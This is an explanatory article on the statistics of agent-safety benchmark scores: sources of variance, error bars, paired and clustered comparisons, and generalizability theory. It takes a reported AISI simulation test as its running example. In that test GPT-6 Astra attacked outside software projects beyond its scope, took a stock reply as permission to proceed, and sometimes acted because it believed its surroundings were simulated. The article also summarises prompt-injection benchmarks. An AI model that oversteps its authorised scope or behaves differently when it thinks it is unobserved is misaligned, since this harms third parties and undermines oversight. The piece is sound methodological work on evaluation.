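# Can a single score from an agent-safety benchmark be interpreted when the sources of its variation are unknown?

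## What does a score from an agent-safety benchmark report?

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, run code, read web pages and send messages, often over many steps and without anyone approving each one. An agent-safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure how often an agent does something it should not, such as carrying out a harmful request or obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. The field is young; *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 such benchmarks, only two of which date from 2023. A benchmark usually reports one percentage per model, the headline rate, which readers use to decide which of two models is safer.

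In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. A supply-chain attack slips malicious code into software that other people then install. The testers put the model into simulated cybersecurity exercises and watched whether it attacked outside software projects that nobody had asked it to touch. Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 6.3%, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). The older GPT-5.5 never did, on a smaller set of tests.

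Astra may be the worse behaved of the two, but how far the scores of 29.2 and 6.3 support that conclusion depends on how they were produced. The technical report explains much of this. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 100 scenarios. They set aside the ten that had most often produced the behaviour in Astra during early testing, and used the other 90 to measure behaviour across the full range. Each scenario ran five times, with a limit of 200 turns.

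Multiplying scenarios by runs per scenario gives only a guess at the sample size, because the passage with the headline rates has no total count of runs and leaves unclear whether the rates pool the ten scenarios with the 90. In one side experiment on the ten scenarios, the multiplication gives 50 samples, but the experiment ended with 49. The passage with the headline rates also has no confidence interval, which is a range of values reasonably consistent with the data.

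### From one task to a percentage

Souly and colleagues print the starting state of five scenarios, and one of them shows what a percentage is calculated from. The model first receives a message describing a hacking contest in which finding a hidden string of text proves success. A second message names the target machine and lists the parts of the network that are in scope. The model then receives a long summary of the work so far, more than nineteen hours without success. The two messages and the summary together form an **item**, which is one task or test case in the benchmark.

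A language model only produces text, so it needs software to pass its commands to a tool, return the output, keep the history and prompt it for the next step. Researchers call this software the **scaffold**. The scaffold in this scenario offers a command line and a way to submit the answer. A second model, mostly Claude Opus 5, simulated the command line by inventing its output. A model together with a particular scaffold is a **system**. Li and colleagues define an agent as a language model plus modules for perceiving, acting and remembering, so an agent by their definition is already a system, and much of it is scaffold.

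A **run** is one complete attempt at an item. A second run of the same item can end differently, because the model generates its text partly at random and small early differences lead to different actions later.

Next, a **grader** turns the run into a score. A grader can be a rule, a check of the environment, a person, or another language model (an LLM judge). Souly and colleagues used LLM judges with detailed instructions and had people check the verdicts. They sorted the behaviour into stages, from looking into an outside project to delivering the malicious code, and the headline rate of 29.2% counts only the runs that reached the last stage. A run does not count toward that rate if, for example, the model prepared an attack and tried to open a fake account but kept failing a simulated CAPTCHA until the budget ran out. Souly and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds on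 what longer runs would have produced.

The last step is to average over all runs and items. The resulting score combines the effects of the scenario, chance and the judge's verdict, and nobody can recover the separate effects from it.

AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, follows the same steps but produces a different kind of score. Each item is a user's request for a harmful job that takes several tool calls, such as a fraud, and the model works with harmless stand-in tools. A checklist for each item covers whether the agent called the right tools, in a sensible order, with content that would serve the purpose. Code settles most of these points, and an LLM judge answers narrow questions that code cannot. If the list has five equally weighted checks and the agent passes three, the item scores 0.6. The benchmark then averages the scores of all items. An average of 48% could mean that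 the agent finished about half of the jobs and refused the rest, or that it got about halfway through every one. Li and colleagues put AgentHarm's result for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, at 48–55% of harmful tasks with no special effort by the attacker, and at 73% with a stock prompt designed to defeat refusals.

Four other benchmarks come up often in this literature:

- AgentDojo measures whether an agent doing everyday work, such as handling email or bank transfers, follows instructions that an attacker has planted in the data it reads (an indirect prompt injection). Code inspects the simulated environment afterwards to see whether the attacker's goal came about.
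- InjecAgent measures the same weakness and counts an attack as successful when the agent makes the tool calls that the planted text asks for. Li and colleagues cite a rate of 24–47% for GPT-4 inside ReAct, a common scaffold that alternates reasoning and action.
- R-Judge makes no agent act at all. A model reads the record of an agent's past behaviour and says whether it was safe, and the grade is the agreement with human labels. Li and colleagues therefore class it as a resource for evaluators, outside their core 40.
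- ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent under pressure to hit a performance target breaks ethical, legal or safety constraints to get there, with LLM judges rating how serious the violation is.

A score of 20% therefore means something different on each of these benchmarks. A higher score is better on R-Judge but worse on the other three.

### What could have been different

Every step from the prompt to the average involved a choice or chance outcome that could have been different. Measurement theorists call each such condition a **facet**. The AISI test shows how much some facets matter.

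- **Items.** On the ten scenarios that had most often drawn the behaviour, Astra completed the attack in 26 of 50 runs, or 52%. Same model, same tools, and the rate is well above the 29.2% of the headline.
- **Wording.** Souly and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions for those ten scenarios, to the effect that anything not on the list was out of scope. The count fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49.
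- **Run.** Any single attempt could have gone otherwise, which is why the testers made five.
- **Grader, and the unit it counts.** A real incident at the institute in the summer of 2026, one of those that prompted the Astra test, involved 122 runs. AISI found 19 distinct out-of-scope actions in ten of them. A grader that counts actions and a grader that counts runs would publish different numbers from the same logs.
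- **Scaffold and budget.** In a later hacking test, the institute warned that better scaffolding, bigger budgets or a human steering the agent could all have improved the results, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) relates. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters that should block this sort of activity, belong here too. The testers switched them off for Astra.
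- **Benchmark.** OpenAI says that in its own browsing and workplace tests Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, which is the opposite order. (Whether benchmarks generally agree on the order of models is a question of its own.)

Scores change when a facet changes, and the standard measure of how much is **variance**, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Variance can be large without affecting comparisons between models. If a harder set of items adds ten points to every model's rate, the gaps between the models stay the same. Comparisons become a problem when a facet changes some models' scores more than others', which is called an **interaction**. The invented numbers below show an interaction in the rates of unsafe behaviour for two models, each run in two scaffolds.

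| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Model B | 12% | 10% | 11% |
| Average | 16% | 8% | 12% |

Both models do better in scaffold 2, by eight points on average. If each had improved by eight points, A would have gone from 20% to 12% and B from 12% to 4%, and A would still be eight points worse. Instead, A drops by 14 points to 6% and B by only two points to 10%, so A is four points better than B in scaffold 2.

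The variance of the four scores is 26 squared percentage points. The difference between the models' averages contributes 1, the difference between the scaffolds contributes 16, and the interaction between model and scaffold contributes 9. A benchmark that used only scaffold 1 would report only the left-hand column. Its readers would see a clear difference between the models, but most of that difference depends on the scaffold.

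Something similar may be at work between Astra and Sol. The scaffold had no human to answer questions, so it sent a stock reply telling the model to proceed using its best judgement. On the ten-scenario subset, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs, and in 44% it treated the stock reply as a yes. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Changing the stock reply to "no" might therefore lower Astra's rate, but it would not affect Sol's, because Sol would never receive the reply. The size of the effect is unknown until someone runs both models with both replies.

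### Three readings of a difference

A reader who sees that one model scored 20% and another 12% on the same benchmark may want to know whether the models differ. That question has at least three meanings, and evidence that settles one can leave the others open.

The gap between scores can be read as a claim about only **these systems on these items**. The question is then whether the gap would persist if the testers ran everything again with the same tasks and the same scaffold. Only chance variation between runs and inconsistency in the grader could change the result. This is the right reading for a company that checks after each update whether any failures on a known list have come back, because it cares only about those cases.

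**These systems on new items.** Most people who consult a benchmark treat its items as a sample of a larger class, such as all the poisoned emails an agent might open, and want to know whether the gap would hold on a fresh sample. It might not, even if rerunning the original items always reproduces it. Suppose the two systems fail 20% and 12% of 25 items, and each system behaves the same way on every run. The gap is then five failures against three, and another 25 items could easily close or reverse that difference of two.

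**The models under other scaffolds.** A developer who plans to build a product around one of the two models will write a new scaffold for it. For that developer, the **object of measurement** is the model, and the scaffold is one more facet that could have been different. Leaderboards list models by name, so readers adopt this reading without noticing. This is the reading under which the left-hand column of the table above misleads.

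How far the Astra and Sol figures can be trusted depends on the reading. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain a 23-point gap when every scenario ran five times, although the rates alone aren't enough to calculate how unlikely. The first reading therefore looks fairly safe.

How well the score predicts behaviour on new scenarios depends on how the original ones were produced. A model wrote them from instructions that included guidance on which situations were likely to bring out the behaviour, and Souly and colleagues name limited coverage as a main remaining weakness. More scenarios from the same pipeline would probably show Astra ahead again, but 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this in ordinary security work. Selection can also bias a comparison between models. The ten-scenario subset consists of cases where Astra had already misbehaved, so comparing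 it with Sol on those ten would be biased against Astra. A separate set, without the summaries of earlier work, came from a search for scenarios with high rates from Sol, so a comparison on that set would be biased against Sol.

On the third reading, the figures establish very little. They come from one simulated set-up with the classifiers off, but OpenAI's standard product has them on. Astra also wrote more often than the older models that its surroundings looked simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason to go ahead. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the rise from model to model, but say they cannot confidently attribute the rise to it. If they are right, some of the gap is an interaction between the model and the simulation, and a more convincing simulation would change the size of the gap.

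## What can be worked out from a published rate alone?

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes the raw result of any evaluation as a table, with a row for each system, a column for each item and a score in each cell. A headline rate is the average of one row. Very different rows can have the same average, so a reader with only the average can calculate some properties of the row exactly and others only as a range.

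Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) introduced most of the tools for these calculations to model evaluation, applying methods that other sciences had long used to plan and analyse experiments. It first treats the benchmark items as a random sample from a much larger population of possible items. It then splits the score on each item into the average the system would get on that item over many runs and the chance deviation from that average in the one observed run.

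### The same rate from different systems

For a yes/no score the split takes a simple form. Say that a system fails an item when it does the unsafe thing, and let pᵢ be the probability that it fails item i on any one run. Let p be the average of all the pᵢ, which the headline rate estimates. Then

p(1 − p) = Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The left side is the total variance of a yes/no result. Var(pᵢ) is the part due to differences between items, and the last term is the part due to chance when the system reruns the same item. The identity holds because the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is p minus the mean of pᵢ², and the mean of pᵢ² is Var(pᵢ) + p². Adding Var(pᵢ) to the last term therefore leaves p − p², which is p(1 − p).

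A rate of 20% gives a total variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for any system on any benchmark. The rate alone doesn't determine how much of that variance comes from item differences and how much from chance, and any split is possible.

Suppose the benchmark has 100 items and the system, which we'll call the uniform system, has a 20% chance of failing each one on any run. Because the items don't differ, the variance of a single result, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, is entirely due to chance. If the testers rerun the benchmark, the failure rate has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of √(0.16/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, so it could easily come out at 16% or 25%. Over ten runs, the probability that the system fails a given item at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

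Now suppose a deterministic system always fails the same 20 items and passes the other 80. All of the 0.16 variance comes from differences between items. Every rerun gives the same results, so after ten runs the share of items with at least one failure is still 20%.

Intermediate cases are possible. A system that fails 40 items half the time and never fails the other 60 also scores 20%. Differences between items then contribute 0.06 to the variance and chance contributes 0.10. A rerun typically moves the rate by about 3.2 points, and over ten runs the system fails nearly all of those 40 items at least once.

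Only the developer of the deterministic system has a list of 20 cases to fix. If the benchmark measures prompt injection, an attacker gains nothing by retrying against that system, but one who can plant each instruction ten times against the uniform system gets through on about 89 of the 100 tasks instead of 20.

The same contrast appears in real data, in milder form. *New Report*, an announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. On questions about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on any one question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about whether an argument was valid, they were less consistent on any one question, but their scores varied less from question to question.

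Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose publishing the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items. It is 0 for the uniform system and 1 for the deterministic one. In their illustration, two agents both score 73%, but their correlations are 0.66 and 0.30. On 100 items, a rerun would move the first agent's rate by about 2.6 points and the second's by about 3.7. In practice, an agent's correlation has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from the 73% alone.

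All this applies only to yes/no scores. With partial credit, as in AgentHarm, even the total variance is unknown, so an average of 48% is compatible with a variance anywhere from zero to 0.25. The yes/no formula gives the largest variance possible for a given average, so error bars based on it tend to be too wide. Miller points out that Meta's Llama 3 report used this formula for fractional scores.

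### What the usual interval covers

A yes/no result with rate p has a total variance of p(1 − p), so an error bar can be calculated from the published rate and the number of items n alone. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% interval, the binomial interval, extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the rate. For a rate of 20% on 100 items, it runs from about 12% to 28%.

The interval measures how far the rate would move if someone drew 100 new items independently from the same population and ran each once. The rate would move by 4 points for both the uniform and the deterministic system. In the uniform system, the movement comes from chance within each run, while in the deterministic system it comes from the selection of items, because a new sample may contain 15 or 26 items that always fail.

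*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with two models whose answers never vary between runs. One gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other gets 52. The number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5 from one sample of questions to the next, so the second model isn't reliably better. Wang also objects that printing this kind of error bar adds no information to a report, because the bars are "just a simple function of the accuracy". That is fair, although printing them saves readers the calculation.

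The binomial interval is usually too wide for a company that cares only about a fixed list of known failures. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model of benchmark results. As NIST explains in its announcement of the paper, the model distinguishes accuracy on the existing questions (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). The binomial interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a claim of significance is hard to interpret unless the evaluator says which kind of accuracy the interval is for.

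Repeated runs make it easy to use the wrong n. Ten runs of 100 items produce 1,000 results, and one formula from Mustahsan and colleagues divides by all 1,000, which gives a standard error of 1.3 points at a rate of 20%. For new items, that is correct only for the uniform system. Ten runs of the deterministic system provide no more information about new items than one run, so its standard error stays at 4 points. Miller warns against pooling results this way because several answers to the same question are not independent. The correct formula, which Mustahsan and colleagues also give, divides only the chance part of the variance by the number of runs.

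The 1.96 relies on an approximation that is poor for small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 sets of results with known true rates and found that at 100 items the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For safety scores, the approximation is worst when the observed rate is zero. If an agent misbehaves on none of 20 items, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width, even though 20 clean results can't prove that the agent never misbehaves. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which need only the number of failures and the number of items. The Wilson interval extends up to 16% for 0 failures in 20 items, and up to 3.7% for 0 in 100.

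The larger problem is that no version of this interval includes the effect of choices held constant throughout the test, such as the LLM judge, the scaffold and the wording of the prompt. If one judge graded every run and is stricter than most, the whole rate shifts, but the spread of results across items does not show it.

An error bar that omits a source of variation is most misleading on large benchmarks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that changing the judge typically moves the rate by 3 points. With 100 items and a binomial error of 4 points, the full error is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, and a 95% interval based on the binomial error alone still contains the true rate about 88% of the time. With 10,000 items, the binomial error shrinks to 0.4 points but the error from the judge stays at 3 points, so the interval contains the true rate only about 20% of the time.

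Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found this pattern in simulations. In two applications to real data, one of them a safety benchmark, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that also allowed for variation across judges and prompts. The larger standard errors allow for a switch to new judges, however, and Messing notes that they are too cautious for someone who only wants to know the rate under one fixed panel of judges.

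### Two rates and the error of their difference

If system A fails 20% of 100 items and system B fails 12% of the same 100, with one run each, the two rates alone can't show whether the eight-point gap is larger than chance would produce. That also depends on how many items both systems failed.

On each item, the difference between the systems is 1 if only A fails, −1 if only B fails, and 0 if both fail or both pass. The variance of these differences is the share of items on which exactly one system fails, minus the square of the gap between the two failure rates. Dividing this variance by the number of items and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap. The gap divided by its standard error is z, and by convention a z above 1.96 counts as a significant difference.

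| Overlap of failures | Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested: A fails everything B fails | 12 | 8 | 0 | 2.7 points | 2.9 |
| Partial | 8 | 12 | 4 | 3.9 points | 2.0 |
| Disjoint: no shared failures | 0 | 20 | 12 | 5.6 points | 1.4 |

Without the item-level results, readers usually treat the two rates as if they came from separate samples of items. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.16/100 + 0.1056/100), or 5.2 points, and z is about 1.6. They would conclude that the gap is not statistically significant, which is wrong if the failures are nested.

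By this calculation, the gap is significant if the systems share at least eight failures. With counts this small, the approximation finds significance too easily. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for comparing two agents on the same items, would require ten shared failures. In the nested case, the gap is significant by either method.

Miller expects models to agree to some extent on which questions are hard, so he calls the item-by-item comparison a "free" gain in precision. The gain depends on the split of the variance. It equals twice the covariance between the two systems' failure probabilities, divided by n, so it is zero if either system has the same failure probability on every item.

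Miller's paper has little data on how large the gain from pairing is in practice. Wang has since measured it for more than 100,000 pairs of models, mostly on mathematics and programming, and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For A and B that would be about 4 points, which puts z at 2.0, almost exactly at the usual threshold for significance. The rule may not hold for safety benchmarks, because all of Wang's data come from tests of correctness. Two models with different safety training might have quite different weaknesses even if they tend to fail the same mathematics problems.

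Averaging over runs, in addition to pairing results by problem, can make much smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to count as different in an unpaired comparison. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Two published rates and the number of items are enough to calculate the largest possible standard error of the gap between the rates. This maximum occurs when the two systems fail on entirely different items and each behaves the same way on every run. If the gap is significant even with that standard error, it is significant however much the systems' failures overlap. A gap between 20% and 12%, for example, is significant by this test with about 190 items.

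Chance in the sampling of scenarios and in the runs is a poor explanation for the gap between 29.2% and 6.3% in the Astra result, assuming both rates came from the same 90 scenarios and the scenarios were independent. The standard error of the gap is then at most 5.8 points, however many runs each scenario had, and the gap of 22.9 points is almost four times that. This calculation doesn't require item-level results, but it doesn't account for variation from the judge or the simulated environment.

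### Items that come in groups

AgentHarm's items are not independent draws, because many are variants of the same behaviour. *AgentHarm* (2024) describes 110 harmful behaviours that were reworded to make 440 tasks. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) uses 176 of the benchmark's test cases, which cover 44 behaviours in four variants each. The request is either detailed or brief, with or without a hint about the tools. An agent that refuses to commit a particular fraud when the request is detailed will probably also refuse when it is brief, so the second refusal is only partly new information.

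Survey statisticians account for this with the **design effect**, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an average. With m items in each group and a correlation ρ between results in the same group, it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For four variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so 176 items are equivalent to 176/2.5, or about 70, independent ones. At a rate of 20%, the standard error rises from 3.0 to 4.8 percentage points. If the variants always agreed, the 176 items would be equivalent to 44 independent ones.

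The 0.5 correlation is an assumption that can't be checked from the published rate. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.74 for school mathematics problems made from the same template, but only about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same code repository. With 176 items in groups of four, those values would leave the equivalent of 55 and 160 independent items, respectively. AgentHarm's variants look more like the mathematics problems, since each group shares a single underlying task. However, the 0.74 is for success rates averaged over 16 attempts, and single runs would correlate less because each adds its own chance error.

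Miller proposes clustered standard errors, which are calculated using the correlation estimated from the results instead of an assumed value. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, a design effect of about 9. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. Anthropic, where Miller works, warns in its summary of the paper that ignoring how questions are grouped can lead researchers to find a difference between models where none exists.

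The ordinary interval does not show the effect of grouping, as one of Qiu's experiments demonstrates. Every sample had 100 mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the score across samples was 2.65 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.24 points when they came from ten templates with ten problems each. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both designs, but it contained the true score in 99% of samples with 100 templates and 51% of samples with ten.

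Clustered methods are also less reliable when there are few groups. In Qiu's tests, a method that resamples whole templates reached 85% coverage with ten templates, against a target of 95%. The equivalent method for programming tasks reached 0% when all 40 tasks came from one repository, because differences between groups can't be estimated from a single group. Qiu got much closer to the target by taking the correlation from other data, such as earlier results of other systems on the same benchmark.

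The Astra scenarios all came from one pipeline and form a single group by origin, so even a clustered standard error couldn't show how much the rate would change if a different team had written them.

### Planning a test, and comparing more than two models

Miller's formulas also work in reverse, to find out how many items a comparison needs. For a paired comparison the number is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K) / δ²

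Here δ is the gap the evaluator wants to detect, and ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two systems' average scores. σ²_A and σ²_B are the two systems' chance variances within items, and K is the number of runs per item. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a true gap of δ at 80%. With ω² at 1/9 and no chance variation, detecting a gap of three points takes 969 items. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 items and larger chance variances, increasing the runs per item from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

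The formula requires each variance separately, but the published rates only put bounds on them. With true rates of 20% and 12% and one run each, detecting the gap takes about 90 items if the failures are nested and about 385 if they are disjoint. Someone planning a follow-up test from the published rates alone could therefore use about four times as many items as needed, or about a quarter as many.

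Leaderboards add a further difficulty because readers use them to make many comparisons at once. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered methods to any number of models. In a simulation of four equally good models, testing all six pairs at the usual 5% level produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. The paper also compares six real models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correcting for the number of comparisons, and three did afterwards. The count of five was the same with or without pairing, so the "free" gain from pairing is not always large enough to change a conclusion.

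The simplest correction, which a reader can apply to any leaderboard, divides the 5% significance level by the number of pairs compared. With 15 pairs, z has to exceed about 2.94 instead of 1.96. Even the nested version of A and B would then barely pass.

Keller and colleagues go beyond averages by fitting a model that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model. NIST reports that on data from 22 language models this often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons, now covers the more routine calculations, using methods it describes as decades old. These methods all need the result on each item, which a headline rate does not include.

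## How can the sources of variation be separated?

Testers can separate the sources of variation only by varying them. Suppose five models attempt the same items in two scaffolds. If every model misbehaves on an item, the likely reason is the item. If every model misbehaves more often in one scaffold, the reason is probably the scaffold. If only one model does, the reason is probably the combination of that model and that scaffold. Testers can use **generalizability theory** to estimate from these results how much variance comes from each source. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Truong and Koyejo name Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) as the comprehensive modern treatment.

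Generalizability theory developed in educational testing. When several teachers mark several essays by each pupil, the older classical test theory splits each mark into a true score and a single error. That error term measures how unreliable the marks are, but the school still doesn't know whether to set more essays or have more teachers mark them. Generalizability theory estimates the error from essays and the error from teachers separately. In an AI evaluation, models correspond to pupils, items to essays, and graders to teachers.

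### Objects, facets and designs

The analyst first chooses the object of measurement. Lasting differences between the objects count as signal, and anything else that can change their order counts as error. The same variation can be either, depending on the object chosen. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), a study of 22 agent benchmarks, treats the fit between a model and a scaffold as signal for a buyer who will deploy the two together, but as error for someone who wants to rank the models alone.

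Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, tested 14 models in three prompt configurations each, for a total of 42 systems. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions scored by an LLM judge, 56% of the variance between the systems came from the configurations. A test that ranks the 42 systems well may therefore rank the 14 models poorly.

A facet is random if the tested conditions represent a wider class, and fixed if they are the only conditions that matter. Messing treats items and prompt wordings as random but judge models as fixed, because researchers usually pick their judges on purpose and don't want to generalize to all possible judges.

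In a crossed design, every model attempts every item in every scaffold. In a nested design, some conditions occur only within others, as when AgentHarm's four variants of a request all belong to one behaviour. Nesting mixes sources of variation that a crossed design would separate. For example, if every developer submits its model in its own scaffold, no analysis of the results can separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

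The work has two stages. In a generalizability study, testers run a crossed or partly crossed design and estimate the variance components. In a decision study, they use those components to calculate how reliable other designs would be before running any of them. For the first stage, Messing recommends a small crossed pilot that covers the conditions that vary in actual use. The pilot's results apply only to the kinds of prompts and judges it included.

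### A model of a single score

Let X be the result of model m on item i in scaffold a. It is 100 if the model does the unsafe thing and 0 if it doesn't, so that averages come out as percentages. The theory writes X as a sum:

X = μ + ν(m) + ν(i) + ν(a) + ν(mi) + ν(ma) + ν(ia) + ν(residual)

Here μ is the average rate over all models, items and scaffolds, and each ν is a deviation from what the earlier terms predict. The main effects ν(m), ν(i) and ν(a) are the general tendencies of the model, the item and the scaffold. The interaction ν(mi) is a model's extra weakness or strength on a particular item, and ν(ma) is its extra weakness or strength in a particular scaffold. ν(ia) is how much riskier or safer an item is in a particular scaffold for all models. The residual contains everything else, including chance within the run.

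Under the model's assumptions, deviations of each kind average zero and are independent of those of other kinds. Their variances, written σ²(m), σ²(i) and so on, therefore add up to the variance of a single outcome.

Benchmarks compare averages, though, not single outcomes. If every model attempts the same n_i items in the same n_a scaffolds, the error variance of a model's average, for the purpose of comparing it with other models, is

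σ²(error) = σ²(mi)/n_i + σ²(ma)/n_a + σ²(residual)/(n_i × n_a)

Each divisor is the number of independent deviations being averaged. A model attempts n_i items, so its item-specific deviations average out as n_i grows. It runs in only n_a scaffolds, however many items it attempts in each, so its scaffold-specific deviations average out only as n_a grows. The residual differs for every combination of item and scaffold, so averaging divides its variance by n_i × n_a.

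The generalizability coefficient compares the signal with this error:

G = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(error))

G also equals the squared correlation between the models' observed averages and those they would get over all items and scaffolds of the kind sampled. Researchers often ask for a G of at least 0.8, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89.

### What cancels from a comparison

The error variance leaves out σ²(i), σ²(a) and σ²(ia). To see why, subtract the score of model B from the score of model A on the same item in the same scaffold. Both scores contain the same μ, ν(i), ν(a) and ν(ia), so these disappear. The difference is

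ν(A) − ν(B) + ν(Ai) − ν(Bi) + ν(Aa) − ν(Ba) + the difference of the residuals

The interactions remain in the gap between the two models' scores because they differ between the models. After averaging, each model adds σ²(error) to the variance of the gap, so the standard error of the gap is √(2σ²(error)).

ν(i) cancels only if A and B attempt the same items, and ν(a) cancels only if they run in the same scaffold.

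**Relative error** is the error that remains in such a comparison. **Absolute error** is the error in a rate taken by itself, which matters when, for instance, a company requires a model to misbehave in fewer than 5% of cases. It is the relative error plus σ²(i)/n_i, σ²(a)/n_a and σ²(ia)/(n_i × n_a), because an unusually tempting set of items or a lax scaffold can push a model over the limit without changing its rank. Replacing relative error with absolute error in the formula for G gives the dependability coefficient, Φ, which can never exceed G. Hardy and colleagues found that Φ was consistently lower than G on nine benchmarks of task success, and near zero on several of them.

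Messing had three LLM judges rate answers from four systems on part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Differences in the judges' general strictness made up 43.8% of the variance of the average rating. These differences are a serious problem for estimating the rate itself, but they would cancel in a comparison of the four systems under the same three judges. Another 16.7% came from disagreement between judges over particular items. Because Messing counts each pair of prompt and answer as an item, this figure combines disagreement about individual prompts with any tendency of a judge to favour one system. Only that tendency would remain after averaging over many prompts.

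### A worked example

Suppose a set of models acts unsafely on about 20% of the items in a safety benchmark. The variance of a single yes/no outcome is then 0.16, or 1,600 squared percentage points. The components below are invented and add up to that total. For simplicity, the scaffold main effect and the item-by-scaffold interaction are zero.

| Component | Squared percentage points | Role in a comparison of models |
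|---|---|---|
| Model | 25 | Signal |
| Item | About 440 to 470 (the rest of the total) | Cancels |
| Model by item | 300 | Error, falls with more items |
| Model by scaffold | 1 or 36 | Error, falls only with more scaffolds |
| Residual | 800 | Error, falls with more items or scaffolds |

A model variance of 25 means that the models' long-run rates typically lie 5 points from their average. The model-by-scaffold variance could be either 1 or 36. A change of scaffold typically moves a model by 1 point relative to the others in the first case and by 6 points in the second.

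The benchmark has 200 items and uses one scaffold. With the smaller interaction, the error variance is 300/200 + 1/1 + 800/200 = 1.5 + 1 + 4 = 6.5, and G is 25/31.5, or 0.79. The standard error of a gap between two models is √(2 × 6.5) = 3.6 points, so a 10-point gap is 2.8 standard errors, above the usual threshold of 1.96.

With the larger interaction, the error variance is 1.5 + 36 + 4 = 41.5. G falls to 25/66.5, or 0.38. The standard error rises to 9.1 points, so the same 10-point gap is only 1.1 standard errors.

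A decision study repeats this arithmetic for other designs:

| Design | Runs per model | G, interaction 1 | 10-point gap in standard errors | G, interaction 36 | 10-point gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 scaffold | 200 | 0.79 | 2.8 | 0.38 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited items, 1 scaffold | Unlimited | 0.96 | 7.1 | 0.41 | 1.2 |
| 200 items, 4 scaffolds | 800 | 0.90 | 4.3 | 0.68 | 2.1 |
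| 50 items, 4 scaffolds | 200 | 0.71 | 2.2 | 0.57 | 1.6 |

The first and last designs use the same number of runs. If scaffolds hardly affect the order of the models, testers should use all 200 runs on different items. If the interaction is 36, it is much better to drop three quarters of the items and run the rest in four scaffolds. The better design depends on the size of the interaction, so testers need to estimate it before choosing.

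Anand prefers to report the minimum detectable difference, which is 1.96 × √(2σ²(error)). For the 200-item test with one scaffold, that is 7.1 points with the smaller interaction and 17.9 with the larger. This standard is looser than the one in Miller's planning formula, because a true gap of exactly this size would be statistically significant only about half the time. Detecting a gap 80% of the time requires a multiplier of 2.8, which raises the two figures to 10.1 and 25.5 points.

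G depends on how varied the tested models are, but the minimum detectable difference doesn't, because its formula doesn't include σ²(m). If the models in the example were more alike, with a variance of 4, G would fall from 0.79 to 0.38 even with the smaller interaction, but the test would measure the gaps between models just as precisely.

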